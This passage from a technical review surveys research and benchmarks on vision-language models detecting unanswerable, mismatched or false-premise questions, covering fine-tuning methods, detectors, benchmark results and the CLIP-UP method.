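In the results Zhang and colleagues report for each subset, LXMERT's gain depends heavily on how subtle the mismatch is. Lower is better for FF95, the false acceptance rate.

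| LXMERT | CLIP-Easy | CLIP-Hard | PT-Easy | PT-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUAF, answerable questions only | 42.39 | 42.60 | 47.30 | 38.12 |
| AUAF, with random mismatches | 60.51 | 51.49 | 56.08 | 42.53 |
| Gain in AUAF | 18.1 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| FF95, answerable questions only | 76.25 | 78.92 | 61.79 | 85.14 |
| FF95, with random mismatches | 0.53 | 45.02 | 23.18 | 75.78 |

LXMERT went from accepting three quarters of the unrelated questions in CLIP-Easy to accepting about one in 190. Its AUAF on that set is close to the maximum possible given its accuracy (60.66). But it still accepts three quarters of the PT-Hard questions, which have a wrong attribute or relation.

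LXMERT's pretraining had already paired photographs with unrelated GQA questions millions of times, but without training the answer head on those pairs. The new fine-tuning used the same kind of pair and applied the mismatch label to the answers. Random mismatches were therefore enough to teach a model to reject unrelated questions, provided the answer head trained on them. About half of LXMERT's gain was available without retraining, since the Mahalanobis score on its internal features had already raised the average AUAF to 47.83.

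The PT-Hard result has a different cause. As with captions, random mismatches seldom depend on a single adjective or preposition, regardless of which output they train.

Part of BUTD's gain in AUAF comes from its average accuracy on answerable questions, which rose by 2.6 points. This may simply be an effect of further training, as the original BUTD had made only one pass through GQA. The separation $S$ leaves accuracy out:

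| Model | CLIP-Easy | CLIP-Hard | PT-Easy | PT-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 0.72 → 0.99 | 0.68 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.92 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| UNITER | 0.70 → 1.00 | 0.69 → 0.84 | 0.73 → 0.94 | 0.64 → 0.73 |
| LXMERT | 0.70 → 1.00 | 0.70 → 0.85 | 0.79 → 0.94 | 0.65 → 0.73 |

Before the new training, the three models were practically equal on PT-Hard. Afterwards, the pretrained models led BUTD by 0.04 on PT-Hard and by about 0.05 on CLIP-Hard. Pretraining may have given them information about details that affected their answers only after the answer head was trained to use it. The lead could equally come from the transformer design or from longer fine-tuning, and even if pretraining is responsible, the comparison doesn't show which objective produced the lead.

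After fine-tuning on random mismatches, UNITER and LXMERT are within about 0.01 of each other on every subset. Any advantage LXMERT may have gained from the mismatched questions in its pretraining is not visible in these results.

### Mixed photographs and combined models

RoI Mixup is an attempt to make finer mismatches without annotation. It keeps a share $\lambda$ of a photograph's detected regions and replaces the rest with regions from another photograph. The targets shrink in proportion:

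$$\tilde{t}_k = \lambda\, t_k.$$

With 36 regions and $\lambda = 0.25$, nine regions remain, and a target of 1 for "brown" becomes 0.25. If the question depends on one region, such as the dog, that region remains a quarter of the time, so the target is right on average. The target is too high for a question that needs two particular regions, because both remain only about 6% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues draw the share $\lambda$ for each example from a Beta$(1,\beta)$ distribution, whose mean is $1/(1+\beta)$, and choose $\beta$ separately for each model. With their settings, BUTD keeps an average of 59% of the regions, UNITER 25% and LXMERT 17%.

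RoI Mixup added 0.6 to 0.7 points to the average AUAF. On PT-Hard, it added 1.2 points for UNITER and 1.0 for LXMERT, partly through higher accuracy. BUTD's improvement on the three harder subsets came entirely from higher accuracy. The model's $S$ fell slightly on each of these subsets, and its FF95 on PT-Hard rose from 80.4% to 83.4%. RoI Mixup mainly removes objects from a scene, so it provides little training in detecting questions that name an object in the image but get its colour wrong.

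The ensemble multiplies the probabilities that the model trained with RoI Mixup and the one trained without it give to each answer:

$$p_k^{\text{ens}} = p_k^{\text{random}} \times p_k^{\text{mixup}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues describe the result as more conservative. The product helps because it penalises disagreement. If both models give "brown" 0.5, the product is 0.25, but if one gives 0.9 and the other 0.2, it is 0.18. Lower probabilities alone would change nothing, since the threshold could be lowered too. The ensemble added another 0.3 to 0.8 points, but it requires running two models. Combining two models trained only on random mismatches might have added as much, but the published comparison does not include such a pair.

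### Why harder mismatches alone did worse

The earlier experiments with captions suggest that training on questions that nearly fit the image would be a more direct remedy. For each photograph, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to select the 1,000 most similar questions and drew the mismatched questions only from these. The average AUAF was 4 to 7 points lower than with random mismatches.

LXMERT did about as well on the two hard subsets as with random pairs (51.39 on CLIP-Hard and 42.96 on PT-Hard). It lost 7 points on CLIP-Easy and 9 on PT-Easy, where its score of 46.95 was slightly worse than with no mismatches. BUTD's FF95 on PT-Easy rose from 66% with no mismatches to 82%.

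Zhang and colleagues conclude that the mismatches need to be diverse. A model trained only on close mismatches has no examples of unrelated questions to reject. The selection may even have taught the model to accept them, because if every mismatched question resembles its photograph, low similarity becomes a sign that the question is answerable. Mislabelled pairs are another likely cause. A question that CLIP ranks as very similar to a photograph is more likely to fit it, and no annotator checked these pairs before they received zeros.

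Another method, Resample, gives more weight to the random mismatches that are hardest for the model. With it, UNITER and LXMERT scored within 0.4 points of their results with plain random pairing, but BUTD fell from 47.02 to 38.07. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra weight falls on questions that are actually answerable. These would be hard for a model because their labels are wrong.

### Earlier detectors trained on labelled questions

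Before these experiments, researchers usually trained a separate detector on questions with relevance labels. *Question Relevance in VQA* (Ray et al., 2016) introduced VTFQ, a dataset of 10,793 random pairings of VQA questions with 1,500 photographs. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority found that 79% of the questions did not apply to the photograph, close to the 77 in 100 found for GQA.

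Their best detectors compared the question with text that another model had generated from the photograph, rather than with the photograph itself. Accuracy, averaged over relevant and irrelevant questions, was 74.5% when the generated text was a caption and 74.6% when it was a question. Detectors based on a question-answering model's output were less accurate. Using the entropy of its answer probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) gave 59.7%, and training a classifier on those probabilities gave 64.2%.

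VTFQ was fairly easy because it paired questions with random photographs. For their dataset QRPE, Mahendru, Prabhu and colleagues (2017), in *The Promise of Premise*, therefore looked for photographs that almost fit the question. They first extracted each question's premises. "What brand of racket is the man holding?", for instance, assumes that there is a man, that there is a racket and that he is holding it. They then searched for the most similar photograph that made exactly one premise about an object or attribute false. For one question about the colour of a fork, QRPE has a photograph of a meal with chopsticks, while VTFQ has one of a man playing baseball.

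QRPE contains 53,911 questions, each paired with one photograph that fits and one that does not, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The best detector took the question, its premises and a generated caption as input and reached 75.3%. It scored 76.7% when an object was missing but only 56.0% when an attribute was wrong. A detector that used image features instead of a caption scored 61.5% on attributes, which suggests that captions leave out some necessary details. Attribute examples were also scarce in training, since they make up only 7% of the false premises.

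Zhang and colleagues tested the caption approach on RGQA with newer models, using BLIP to write the captions and a fine-tuned BERT to compare them with the questions. With LXMERT supplying the answers, the detector nearly matched random-mismatch training on CLIP-Easy, with an AUAF of 60.39. On PT-Hard it reached only 33.18, five points below LXMERT with no mismatch training. A caption can show that a question is about a different scene, but it rarely mentions every colour and position the question might get wrong.

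People seem to want such a check. In the 2016 study, workers compared a system that always answered with one that could call a question irrelevant. They preferred the second system in 65.8% of cases and the first in 1.6%. But about four fifths of the questions were irrelevant, which favoured a system that declines often.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A model that learns to reject questions might become worse at answering them. Zhang and colleagues checked this with LXMERT on GQA's test questions, but the column headings in their table appear to be in the wrong order. They list the original model's accuracy as 77.8 overall, 45.0 on yes-or-no questions and 60.3 on open questions, and an overall figure cannot be higher than both of its parts. Tan and Bansal had published the same three numbers for LXMERT as 77.8 on yes-or-no questions, 45.0 on open questions and 60.3 overall. The table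 below uses Tan and Bansal's order.

| LXMERT on GQA's test questions | Overall | Yes-or-no | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.3 | 77.8 | 45.0 |
| With random mismatches | 60.0 | 76.3 | 45.6 |
| With RoI Mixup as well | 60.5 | 77.1 | 45.8 |
| Ensemble | 60.7 | 77.1 | 46.2 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. The 1.5-point drop on yes-or-no questions may come from the mislabelled pairs. For example, "Is there a dog?" can be answered for any photograph, but random pairing marks all its answers as wrong. These figures assume that the model answers every question. In practice, any threshold strict enough to catch subtle mismatches would also reject some valid questions.

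An earlier attempt reduced accuracy far more. *Regularizing Attention Networks for Anomaly Detection in Visual Question Answering* (Lee, Cheon and Han, 2020) continued training four attention networks on abnormal inputs, with equal scores for all answers as the target. BUTD's accuracy on VQA 2.0 fell from 62.6% to 54.9%, and the other three lost between 0.9 and 2.3 points. Detection barely improved in most cases. Updating only the layers after the point where BUTD combines image and question halved its loss of accuracy, so part of the damage came from changes to the earlier layers.

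Lee and colleagues had more success training the attention weights, which determine how strongly the model links words to image regions. They penalised strong links on abnormal inputs and treated weak links at test time as a sign of a mismatch. Three of the four models lost less than one point of accuracy. On QRPE, this method reached 78.0% with BUTD and 89.1% with another network, but only 59.7% and 56.6% with the remaining two, which have several sets of attention weights. Lee and colleagues suspect that some sets focus on question words such as "what" whether or not the question fits the image.

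### Random wrong images and a current model

Adding mismatched questions during fine-tuning also works for models that write out their answers. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions paired with the right image, a blank image and wrong images. For blank and wrong images, the target was a sentence declining to answer. On these images, the original model answered 45% of the time as if the image supported the question. Fine-tuning on correct pairs alone raised this rate to 96%, while adding the blank and wrong images cut it to 6%. Wrong images chosen at random worked as well as ones chosen to cover similar and different subjects.

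Most of the remaining errors again involve the closest mismatches. After training with random wrong images, the model still answered 16% of questions paired with a wrong image from the same domain, such as another chest X-ray, but only 1% of those paired with an image from a different domain. It also declined 24% of the questions it should have answered, up from 2%.

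## False premises put to current models

Unlike most models tested on RGQA in 2023, current models can point out that an object mentioned in the question is missing from the image. In tests from 2026, however, many still answered as if it were there, especially when the image contained something similar.

### Spatial questions about absent objects

*PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten models on 258 COCO photographs. Each photograph comes with the names of two similar-looking objects, one present and one absent. For example, one photograph contains a newspaper but no magazine and no television. The models answer four questions about each photograph.

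| Question | Suitable response | Ten models, average | Qwen3.5-Plus | Qwen3.5-Plus with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the newspaper in the image? | Yes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Is the magazine in the image? | No | 76.0 | 79.8 | 78.3 |
| Is the television mainly in the upper half or the lower half? | There is no television | 71.9 | 93.8 | 63.2 |
| Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half? | There is no magazine | 45.2 | 74.8 | 36.8 |

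Each score is the percentage of suitable responses across all photographs. The averages here cover the ten models without step-by-step reasoning, but the published averages also include five runs with reasoning.

The television question is the control condition. It has the same form as the last question, but the absent object need not resemble anything in the picture. Replacing it with a similar-looking object lowers the average by 27 points. The two magazine questions differ by 31 points, although both concern the same absent object. Many models therefore answer correctly when asked directly whether there is a magazine, but answer as if there were one when the question assumes it.

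The models vary widely:

| Model and year | Ordinary absent object | Similar absent object | Similar absent object, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus (2026) | 93.8 | 74.8 | 36.8 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite (2026) | 83.0 | 68.6 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) | 88.4 | 58.1 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 81.4 | 58.1 | 40.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 86.1 | 51.2 | |
| Llama 3.2 11B (2024) | 86.4 | 46.9 | |
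| Seed-2.0-Mini (2026) | 76.7 | 45.0 | 27.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 60.1 | 28.3 | |
| Gemma 3 12B (2025) | 44.2 | 19.0 | |
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 19.4 | 1.9 | |

A Qwen model chose the object pairs and another Qwen model graded the responses, which could have favoured Qwen. But when GPT-5.4-mini graded the same responses, Qwen3.5-Plus stayed in first place and the average gap between ordinary and similar objects was 28 points. Seed-2.0-Lite's score changed the most, falling from 68.6 to 54.3 on similar objects. It often pointed out that the object was missing and then gave the position of something else, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted such answers less often.

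Every spatial question has a false premise, so a model that rejected them all would get full marks. The benchmark measures how often models accept a false premise, but not how well they distinguish false premises from true ones.

### How the models go wrong

Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasoning models' errors. They looked at cases where a model correctly denied that an object was in a photograph, then answered a spatial question as if it were there. These cases make up more than two thirds of the errors on spatial questions about similar objects. In the most common type, the model treats the real object as evidence for the absent one. In a less common type, it cites no visual evidence and assumes that the object exists because the question mentions it.

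The magazine question shows the first type. Qwen3.5-Plus began its reasoning by looking for the magazine and found a person on a bench holding a large folded paper, which it described as looking like "a newspaper or a large magazine". It then located the paper on the person's lap and concluded that the magazine was in the lower half, without returning to whether there was a magazine.

In another example, which doesn't fit either type neatly, Qwen3.5-Plus rejected the premise in its reasoning but not in its answer. Asked whether the licence plate was left or right of a street sign, it correctly concluded that there was no licence plate. It then reasoned that it still had to answer, considered which nearby sign the user might have mistaken for a plate, and chose "right".

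Reasoning made this problem worse, lowering the average score for similar absent objects from 60.9 to 40.2 across the five models tested with and without it. When the models were asked directly whether the same objects were present, their average rose slightly, from 79.3 to 81.2, so reasoning did not make them worse at detecting that an object was missing. The reasoning versions of the two Qwen3-VL models are trained separately, so training may explain some of their decline. But scores also fell for Qwen3.5-Plus and the two Seed models, and more reasoning effort did not consistently improve the Seed models' scores.

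Wang and colleagues also measured attention to the real object in 50 question pairs. While the model was generating its answer, the average attention per token was 17% higher for the spatial question than for the direct one. The median hardly changed (0.0025 against 0.0024), so the result only weakly supports their idea that the model becomes fixated on the real object.

### The same wrong description over several turns

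Someone who asks about a magazine when the image shows a newspaper may mean the newspaper, so "the lower half" can be a useful answer. *FPCO-Dialog* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, September 2026) therefore measures how often models correct a wrong description, but does not count every failure to correct it as an error.

Twenty models from 2024 to 2026 answered ten questions about one object in each of 1,080 images. The first three questions describe the object correctly, and the other seven repeat the same wrong description. This description gets the object's identity wrong for a third of the images (a train becomes a bus), an attribute wrong for another third (a green train becomes red) and its location wrong for the rest. Each model sees its earlier answers as the conversation continues.

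GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged whether each response corrected the false description, and their judgements agreed well with two people's on a sample of 360 responses. A response can correct the user and still answer the question. For example, when a question called a dog a cat and asked whether its mouth was open, Qwen3.6-Plus pointed out that the animal was a dog and then answered "yes".

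The table gives the percentage of false descriptions that six of the models corrected over the seven turns.

| Model and year | All | Identity | Attribute | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max (2024) | 69 | 96 | 80 | 31 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus (2026) | 63 | 90 | 71 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (2026) | 59 | 80 | 65 | 31 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 48 | 85 | 46 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 29 | 42 | 37 | 9 |
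| GPT-5 (2025) | 8 | 14 | 9 | 1 |

The better models were not correcting users indiscriminately. Averaged over all 20 models, only about 1% of responses to correct descriptions contained a correction.

Newer models did not always correct more. GPT-4o corrected six times as many descriptions as GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 fell between them. GPT-5 may have noticed errors that it didn't correct, since it may have been trained to answer briefly and overlook harmless slips. Its hidden reasoning also counts towards the test's limit on output length, which may have left little room for a correction.

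On average, the 20 models corrected 56% of false premises about identity, 41% about attributes and 15% about locations. The order is similar on RGQA, where replaced objects were easier to detect than wrong attributes or relations, but here the reason may be that a question can often be answered despite a wrong location. If a picture contains only one gray road bicycle, a model can check whether "the gray road bicycle on the right" has drop handlebars even if the bicycle is on the left.

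The wording of the false descriptions also affects how often models correct them. Ma and colleagues rewrote the descriptions for 30 images and tested three models. Locations still had the lowest correction rate, at 59% compared with 75% for identities and 73% for attributes, but the gap was much smaller than with the original wording.

Repeating a false description made some models less likely to correct it. GPT-5.4 corrected 37% of the false descriptions the first time and 27% the seventh time. For half of the 20 models, the rate fell by more than five percentage points. Some of this drop may be reasonable, since there is less need to correct the user a second time. But once a model has answered a question about "the bus", its answer becomes part of the conversation, which could make it more likely to keep using the wrong name.

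### What a strong instruction changes

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (April 2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, measured abstention more directly. Their benchmark, MM-AQA, has 2,079 items: 553 questions from university-level science and engineering exams and 1,526 about long documents. About half are unanswerable. A program makes items unanswerable by hiding or damaging the evidence, adding a contradiction, or changing the question so that it needs information that is not there. Missing information is therefore more common in MM-AQA than a false premise.

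The models tested were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, all from 2025. The ordinary prompt left the models free to abstain. A second prompt told them to abstain when unsure and warned of consequences for wrong answers. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained and the percentage of answerable questions it got right.

| Model | Questions | Abstained, ordinary prompt | Abstained, strong instruction | Right, ordinary prompt | Right, strong instruction |
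|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Exams | 1.2 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 59.7 |
| | Documents | 17.0 | 71.2 | 67.3 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5 | Exams | 4.9 | 37.2 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| | Documents | 2.0 | 53.5 | 62.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Exams | 4.0 | 18.2 | 50.0 | 47.3 |
| | Documents | 3.6 | 37.9 | 58.2 | 59.8 |

With the ordinary prompt, the models answered between 83% and 99% of the unanswerable questions. These figures may be slightly too high, because a program identified objections by searching for set phrases such as "I don't know" and could have missed those worded differently.

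The rise from 1% to 41% that Madhusudhan and colleagues highlight is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the exam questions. From the model's overall abstention rate with the instruction, we calculate that it declined only about 5% of the answerable exam questions, compared with 42% of the unanswerable ones. The instruction therefore did more than make the model cautious about everything. The model could distinguish many of the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones, but did not act on this until it was instructed to.

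Two vision-language models from the same families as those tested first judged whether each altered item was unanswerable. The benchmark included items that both models judged unanswerable, and people reviewed those on which the models disagreed. So models of this kind could often identify the problem when asked to check for it, but they almost never mentioned it while answering.

Abstention rates differed greatly by type of alteration. With the strong instruction and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 78.5% of the exam questions that had been rewritten to ask for something unavailable, a change often recognisable from the text alone. It abstained on only 26.2% when the question was unchanged and part of the image was missing. The harder cases are again those where the model has to compare an ordinary-looking question with the image.

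Adding a second model to check the answers raised abstention further. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles and the ordinary prompt, abstention on unanswerable exam questions reached 82.9%, but accuracy on answerable ones fell from 60.7% to 38.2%.

Models can catch more false premises when they check for them separately from answering. In *Grounding the Ungroundable* (November 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 68 of 150 false premises while answering, but caught 138 when asked only to check the question's assumptions. Adding this check raised the overall score by 3.5 points on VistaQA, the benchmark the paper's system was built for. The check also wrongly flagged 13% of the questions with true premises, so it must be more precise before it can run on every question.

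Models can even accept the false premise that they have been given an image. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a test that used 200 visual questions without any images. The models, all from 2025, included Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 with its 5.1 and 5.2 updates. They confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases.

### The newest systems

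The strongest public models in December 2026 are newer than any of these. No false-premise scores are readily available for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, though some may exist. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (September 2026) tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra and five other systems on 55 vision benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra did well on visual reasoning, video and several expert fields. The systems had more trouble with precise geometry and specialised visual detail.

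Better vision should help a model detect that an object is missing, but the model may still accept a question that assumes the object is there. The models in *PVFH-Bench* recognised 97% of the objects that were present but still accepted most of the false premises about similar objects. The newest models' performance also can't be inferred from older scores, since GPT-5 corrected far fewer false descriptions on FPCO-Dialog than its predecessor, GPT-4o.

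### Unrelated questions have become easy

Questions paired with random images had become less of a problem by 2024. In *TUBench* (October 2024), He, Zhang and colleagues tested 28 models on 2,354 questions about photographs, computer code, geometry diagrams and tables. They remark that current models easily reject such randomly paired questions. The 2016 relevance dataset was built from random pairs, as was part of the later benchmark MM-UPD.

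To check this, they took 50 unanswerable questions that people had written for particular photographs. One asks whether a cabinet contains novels, when the books in it are too small to identify. They then paired the same questions with other photographs. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model recognised as unanswerable.

| Photograph | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
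|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 60.0 |
| Similar scene, some objects missing | 92.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 | 88.0 |
| Random | 96.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 98.0 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, LXMERT accepted about three quarters of RGQA's unrelated questions. The 2024 models accepted only 2% to 4% of such questions, and they still accepted answerable ones. GPT-4o's published scores on the full set of photograph questions imply that it rejected only about 13 of the 250 answerable questions.

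The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because TUBench's prompt offered "unanswerable" as an answer and LXMERT had no such option. MM-AQA shows how much the prompt can matter. The improvement was also limited to the stronger models. BLIP-2 with the OPT language model and InstructBLIP with Vicuna recognised none of the unanswerable questions about photographs.

The original photographs were harder because the relevant objects were usually visible but the necessary detail was hidden, too small or outside the frame. GPT-4o was right on only 50% of the questions about hidden information, about the same as guessing. For the table questions, people had covered a cell needed for the answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (September 2026) notes that a classifier can identify these items with over 99% accuracy from the image alone. To test whether the models used this shortcut, He and colleagues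 had covered irrelevant cells in answerable tables. Accuracy hardly changed, so the models do not seem to have relied on the shortcut.

### InstructBLIP and models without ITM

Most current models were not trained on ITM, so it is hard to learn about the objective from their failures. InstructBLIP is an exception because it inherited its ITM-trained Q-Former from BLIP-2. *UNK-VQA* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) compared it with Otter and OpenFlamingo, which were trained without ITM, and with OpenAI's GPT-4V.

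The dataset's roughly 10,000 items were made by replacing a noun in a VQA 2.0 question, adding or removing a negation, swapping the photograph for a similar one, or covering an object in it. At least three people judged whether each question could still be answered after the change. The models were asked to label the question answerable or unanswerable, choose among four answers including "unanswerable", or answer freely. The table gives their accuracy in percent when the prompt contained no examples.

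| Model | Trained on ITM | Answerable or not | Four options | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B | Yes | 44.0 | 22.4 | 10.9 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | Yes | 54.8 | 18.4 | 12.4 |
| Otter 7B | No | 40.9 | 20.3 | 8.7 |
| OpenFlamingo 7B | No | 31.5 | 26.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4V, 100 questions only | Not disclosed | 58.0 | 38.0 | 30.0 |

InstructBLIP beat both models without ITM in two of the three formats, but most of these scores are too low for the lead to mean much. Random guessing would get 50% in the first format and 25% in the second. Some errors were also failures to follow the instructions, such as the roughly 10% of Otter's responses in the first format that chose neither "answerable" nor "unanswerable". GPT-4V's score in that format has a margin of error of about ten points, so GPT-4V may be no better there than the larger InstructBLIP.

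Even a clear lead would be weak evidence for ITM, because the models also differ in their language models, training data and instruction tuning. InstructBLIP uses Vicuna, while Otter and OpenFlamingo use MPT. InstructBLIP's training also included answering questions about images, which could explain its advantage on free-form answers. Enlarging its language model from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised its score in the first format by 10.8 points, more than three times the smaller version's lead over Otter.

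*TUBench* tests two versions of InstructBLIP whose Q-Formers were both pretrained with image-text matching (ITM). The version with Vicuna as its language model recognised none of the 250 unanswerable questions about photographs. The published scores for the FlanT5 version imply that it recognised about 71 and wrongly rejected only about 6 of the 250 answerable ones. LLaVA-1.6 has no ITM training, and its results also depend heavily on the language model. When Guo and colleagues let it answer "unanswerable", its accuracy on UNK-VQA was 21.5% with Vicuna 13B and 49.3% with the smaller Mistral 7B.

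Guo and colleagues also trained older models to recognise unanswerable questions, using 7,000 items from UNK-VQA. LXMERT, whose pretraining included ITM, labelled only 48.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 45.2% for UpDn, which had no vision-language pretraining. BLIP reached 57.9% with a separate output for answerability but 45.2% when "unanswerable" was one of the possible answers. Changing how BLIP could express a refusal thus made a difference of 12.7 points, compared with the 3.3-point gap between LXMERT and UpDn.

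## An image-question similarity signal added to a current model: CLIP-UP

Vardi and colleagues kept the answering model fixed and gave it an extra input signaling how well the image and question match, rather than comparing models trained with and without image-text matching (ITM). Their method, CLIP-UP, computes this signal with contrastively trained encoders, so it tests contrastive pretraining, not ITM. They applied it to six open models from 2023 to 2025, none of which was trained to output a matching score.

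### How the signal reaches the language model

For an open question, CLIP-UP works in four steps:

1. An image encoder turns the photograph into a vector $\mathbf{a}$ of 768 numbers, and a text encoder turns the question into a vector $\mathbf{b}$ of the same length. Both encoders belong to Structure-CLIP, a variant of CLIP.
2. The method multiplies the two vectors number by number, $\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{a}\odot\mathbf{b}$.
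3. A linear layer projects the product into a vector $\mathbf{e} = W\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{c}$, which is as long as the vectors the language model uses for words.
4. The language model receives $\mathbf{e}$ along with its usual image and text vectors and produces an answer.

Training changes only $W$ and $\mathbf{c}$. The training data contain answerable questions with their answers and unanswerable ones with the target "I cannot answer."

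The element-wise product of an image vector and a question vector keeps information that their cosine similarity loses. Take an image vector $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, \tfrac13)$ and two questions with vectors $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13, \tfrac23)$ and $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$. The products are $(\tfrac49, \tfrac29, \tfrac29)$ and $(\tfrac29, \tfrac49, \tfrac29)$. The entries of each product add up to $\tfrac89$, which is the cosine similarity, since all three vectors have length 1. A layer that received only this similarity would treat the two questions alike. A layer that receives the products can weight them by $(1, -1, 0)$ and get $\tfrac29$ for the first question and $-\tfrac29$ for the second. It can also recover the similarity with the weights $(1, 1, 1)$.

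For a multiple-choice question, CLIP-UP joins the question to each of the four options, as in "What color is the dress? Blue", computes one product per option, and gives all four products to the linear layer at once. One of the four texts should fit the image well if the question has a correct option; otherwise, all four should fit badly.

A second version of the method also fine-tunes the language model with LoRA, a low-cost technique that leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and learns a small correction $\Delta W = BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. Vardi and colleagues insert the match signal into the correction:

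$$\Delta W = B\,\big(P'(\mathbf{u}) + C\big)\,A.$$

Here $P'$ is another learned projection, and $C$ is a learned matrix that does not depend on the input. Because of $P'$, the correction can change with the image and question. If $P'$ outputs zero, the correction is fixed, as in ordinary LoRA.

### Structure-CLIP

In *Structure-CLIP*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2023) follow NegCLIP in fine-tuning CLIP on altered COCO captions to make it more sensitive to word order. They point out that NegCLIP's swaps can leave the meaning unchanged, since "black and white cows" are also white and black cows. Their program first parses the caption into objects, attributes and relations, then swaps either the two objects in a relation or the attributes of two different objects.

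Let $s$ be the image's similarity to the true caption, $s^-$ its similarity to the altered one and $\gamma$ a margin. Structure-CLIP adds this term to the contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\; \gamma - s + s^-).$$

The term is zero once the true caption leads by at least $\gamma$. The paper calls the two quantities distances, but the formula favours the true caption only if they are similarities.

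The table gives accuracy in percent on ARO's attribute and relation tests.

| Model | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.1 | 59.8 |
| Fine-tuned on COCO captions | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| With random swaps | 73.9 | 77.7 |
| With swaps based on parsed captions | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| With an extra encoder for the parsed caption | 82.3 | 84.7 |

Some of the gain may come from recognising odd sentences, as with NegCLIP, since the language model OPT scores 79.8 and 84.7 without the image.

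The original weights are not public, so Vardi and colleagues trained their own copy from a larger CLIP model. CLIP-UP uses that copy's image and text encoders but not its extra encoder.

### Three ways to spoil a multiple-choice question

The main benchmark is MM-UPD, which Miyai, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024). They started from MMBench, a multiple-choice test of visual abilities, removed the questions that GPT-4 could answer without the image, and made the rest unanswerable in three ways. The examples below assume a photograph of a brown dog and the question "What colour is the dog?"

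| Kind | Change | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing answer | The correct option disappears | Black, white or grey? | 820 |
| Wrong options | The options come from another question | Two, three or four? | 919 |
| Wrong image | The image comes from another question | A photograph without a dog | 356 |

Only questions paired with the wrong image are unanswerable in the sense used for RGQA. To notice that the correct answer is missing, the model must compare each option with the image, but it can often tell from the text alone that the options don't fit the question.

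The main score, dual accuracy, counts a success only if the model answers the original question correctly and rejects its spoiled version for every rotation of the answer options. A model that always answers or always refuses therefore scores zero.

High accuracy on ordinary questions does not guarantee high dual accuracy. Miyai and colleagues report that on the original questions in the missing-answer set, the open model LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 86.0% and GPT-4o scored 83.2%. LLaVA-OneVision-7B's dual accuracy was only 4.5%, while GPT-4o's was 45.6%. A response from Ovis2-16B, which Vardi and colleagues tested, shows how this can happen. The model correctly stated that a photograph showed one cat, then chose "two" because it was the closest option.

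### Results on multiple-choice questions

The table gives dual accuracy in percent, averaged over the three kinds. "Vector" is CLIP-UP's extra input alone, and "vector and LoRA" is the second version.

| Model | Original | Best prompt | LoRA | Vector | Vector and LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.1 | 38.1 | 50.3 | 51.2 | 53.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.0 | 49.9 | 55.7 | 54.9 | 56.1 |
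| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.4 | 39.0 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 62.3 |
| InternVL3-1B | 0.0 | 29.1 | 54.2 | 49.8 | 58.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.0 | 70.4 | 71.6 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Ovis2-16B | 9.7 | 71.7 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 80.6 |

The first column exaggerates the improvement because its prompt tells the model to answer with the letter of the correct option. Without that instruction, InternVL3-8B rises from 0 to 39.5%, and it reaches 70.4% when told it may reject flawed questions. But the best prompts also have an advantage, because they name the kind of flaw to look for, which a user would not know in advance.

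The vector alone beats ordinary LoRA on four of the six models, and the vector with LoRA does so on all six. The table breaks the results down by kind, and each cell gives dual accuracy for LoRA, the vector, and the vector with LoRA, in that order.

| Model | Missing answer | Wrong options | Wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.8 / 47.8 / 49.3 | 54.7 / 54.7 / 56.6 | 52.3 / 51.1 / 53.4 |
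| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.6 / 54.0 / 54.3 | 59.9 / 55.7 / 60.5 | 59.6 / 55.1 / 53.7 |
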